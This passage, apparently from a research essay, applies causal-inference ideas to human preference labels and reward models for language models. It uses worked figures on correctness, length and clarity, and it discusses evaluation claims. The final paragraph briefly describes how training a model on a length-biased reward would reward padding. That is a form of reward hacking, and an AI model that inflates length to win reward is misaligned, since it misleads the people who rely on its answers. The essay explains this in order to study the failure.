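Helpfulness can work in the same way. Suppose researchers score helpfulness by giving a response one point for being correct and one for being long enough to cover the question. They start with a short, incorrect answer and add one point by either correcting it or lengthening it. For the annotators in the two-factor example, the corrected version beats the original 88% of the time, the lengthened version beats the original 72% of the time, and the corrected version beats the lengthened one 75% of the time. If the annotators disliked length as much as they like it now, the lengthened version would beat the original only 28% of the time, so adding a point of helpfulness this way would make the response less popular.

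Randomisation doesn't solve this problem. *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2024) describes two trials that test an operation under the same protocol in similar patients. In one, experienced surgeons operate on the high-risk patients. In the other, risk doesn't affect which surgeon operates. The death rates differ because the protocol doesn't specify which surgeons should operate on which patients. Similarly, two research teams could ask different language models to make responses more helpful. If one model corrects errors in 80% of cases and adds length in the rest, its versions win 85% of the time. If the other corrects errors in 20% and adds length in the rest, its versions win 75% of the time.

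The ambiguity is harmless if every way of making the change has the same effect. Spirtes and Scheines show this with a second version of their example, in which the risk depends only on total cholesterol. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* quotes a practical test for weight loss. If several treatments reduce weight through different mechanisms and improve health by similar amounts, the weight loss itself may be responsible. Researchers could test clarity the same way, by shortening the sentences in some responses, reordering the argument in others and defining the technical terms in the rest. If all three changes raised the win rate by similar amounts, "annotators reward clarity" would be a fair summary. Otherwise, the researchers should report the three effects separately.

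### Whether an effect needs a stated change

Some researchers reject the idea that a factor's effect is meaningful only once someone has specified how to change the factor. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that this requirement would rule out states such as obesity as causes. Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, defines the effect of obesity through a hypothetical minimal change, which sets a person's obesity and alters only its consequences. He points out that scientists study the effect of smoking on cancer even if they can control only cigarette advertising. That effect is worth knowing because it stays the same across different policies for reducing smoking.

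This reply works well for a factor such as word count, if annotators respond to it directly. It is less useful for the helpfulness score, which is just the sum of its parts, because requiring a minimal change doesn't determine whether to raise the score by correcting a response or by lengthening it. Pearl accepts that obesity is a collection of factors and that a partly specified action produces a range of values. In the example, adding one point of helpfulness produces a win rate between 72% and 88%.

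A written edit instruction can narrow the range of possible changes. Reber and colleagues cite Hernán's 2016 article *Does Water Kill?* and accept that some ambiguity is unavoidable. They compare an instruction to make a response "more helpful" with a much more specific one that also asks for additional relevant information or clarification. Researchers can then read the rewrites and revise the instruction until it produces the change they intended. The result supports a claim about responses rewritten by a particular model under a particular instruction, which is narrower than a claim about helpfulness but has a definite meaning.

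The information added still depends on the rewriting model. Hernán and Robins argue that nobody can remove all vagueness from a causal question, and that experts have to agree on which details don't matter. When specifying an exercise programme, for instance, they needn't say whether people should run clockwise or anticlockwise around a park. For edited responses, repeating the experiment with a different rewriting model would help show whether the unspecified details matter.

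### Matching claims to evidence

The table applies these points to clarity.

| Claim | Least evidence that supports it | Assumption most likely to fail | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity predicts labels | The clearer response wins more than half the time in new pairs from the same source | Later pairs will come from similar prompts, systems and people | In a large new sample, the clearer response wins half the time |
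| Clarity is a label cause | People choose between responses whose clarity researchers set at random, by a stated method | The method changes nothing else that affects people's choices | Changing clarity alone makes no difference, on average or for any group of prompts or people |
| Clarity is a score cause | A reward model's scores differ between rewrites with more and less clarity | The two rewrites have the same side effects | The scores stay the same whenever clarity alone changes |
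| Clarity is an intended quality | The designers state that they want to reward it in cases of this kind | The researchers' measure of clarity matches what the designers meant | The designers see pairs that differ only in measured clarity and don't want the clearer response to score higher |

Papers often use stronger words than their methods support. Joshi and colleagues sort claims into three levels: associations, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about what would have happened in a particular case. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers on the inner workings of AI models, they found that readers could interpret about half as stronger than the evidence allowed. They inferred each claim's strength from verbs such as "encodes", so their finding is about wording and doesn't show that the results were wrong.

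Even a perfect experiment on what causes labels can't settle the counterfactual question of why a particular response won a particular comparison. In the two-factor example, the correct response wins 95% of the time when it is longer and 75% of the time when it is shorter. Making it shorter must therefore turn a win into a loss in at least 20% of comparisons, and in at most 25%, because the shorter version loses only 25% of the time. As a share of the 95% that the correct, longer response wins, being longer was decisive in 21% to 26%. By the same reasoning, being correct was decisive in 74% to 79% of those wins. The data can't show which individual wins these were, because nobody can judge the same pair for the first time under both conditions.

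### Three results that fall short

Accuracy on held-out labels supports only the first claim in the table, because the test pairs usually contain the same correlations as the training pairs. In the earlier example, annotators ignore length and the correct response is longer in 90% of pairs. A reward model that used only length would correctly predict 82% of the held-out labels, not far below the best possible 90%. If a new system made the correct response longer in only half the pairs, the reward model's accuracy would drop to 50%.

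Flat average scores across lengths, such as those reported for CausalRM, don't rule out an effect of length on the score. For example, a reward model might add 2.02 points for correctness and 0.92 for being long. If 80% of short responses and 34% of long ones are correct, their average scores are 1.62 and 1.61, even though lengthening any short response would raise its score by 0.92.

Robustness to an injected phrase is evidence only about that phrase. A reward model could be unaffected by "Sure, here is the response:" and still add 0.92 points for length. Correcting one bias also doesn't guarantee that others are corrected. The retraining by Bharadwaj and colleagues brought reward models much closer to people's choices on vagueness, but moved them further away on lists.

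### Usefulness without causes

Developers may reasonably reply that a method can be useful without identifying causes. Movva and colleagues greatly improved a reward model's accuracy on safety questions by changing labels, without establishing why people had disliked refusals. Paulo and Belrose defend autoencoder features on similar grounds, as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features a model truly uses. Joshi and colleagues discuss a broader version of this view by Nanda and colleagues, who propose choosing test tasks relevant to the final goal and judging methods by their results.

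Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would work on that task but fail elsewhere. They cite evidence that classifiers built on autoencoder features fail when the data change. If developers knew which assumptions a method relies on, they would know what to check before using it on new data.

How much this matters depends on what developers do with the reward model. In the example where annotators ignore length, a model that scores only length would still pick the correct one of two existing responses 90% of the time. Developers could rely on it to make that choice as long as they kept checking it against new labels. But if they used it to train a language model, they would reward padding, and the responses might become longer without becoming more accurate. Training on a reward changes the factors themselves, so its success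 depends on what those changes cause.
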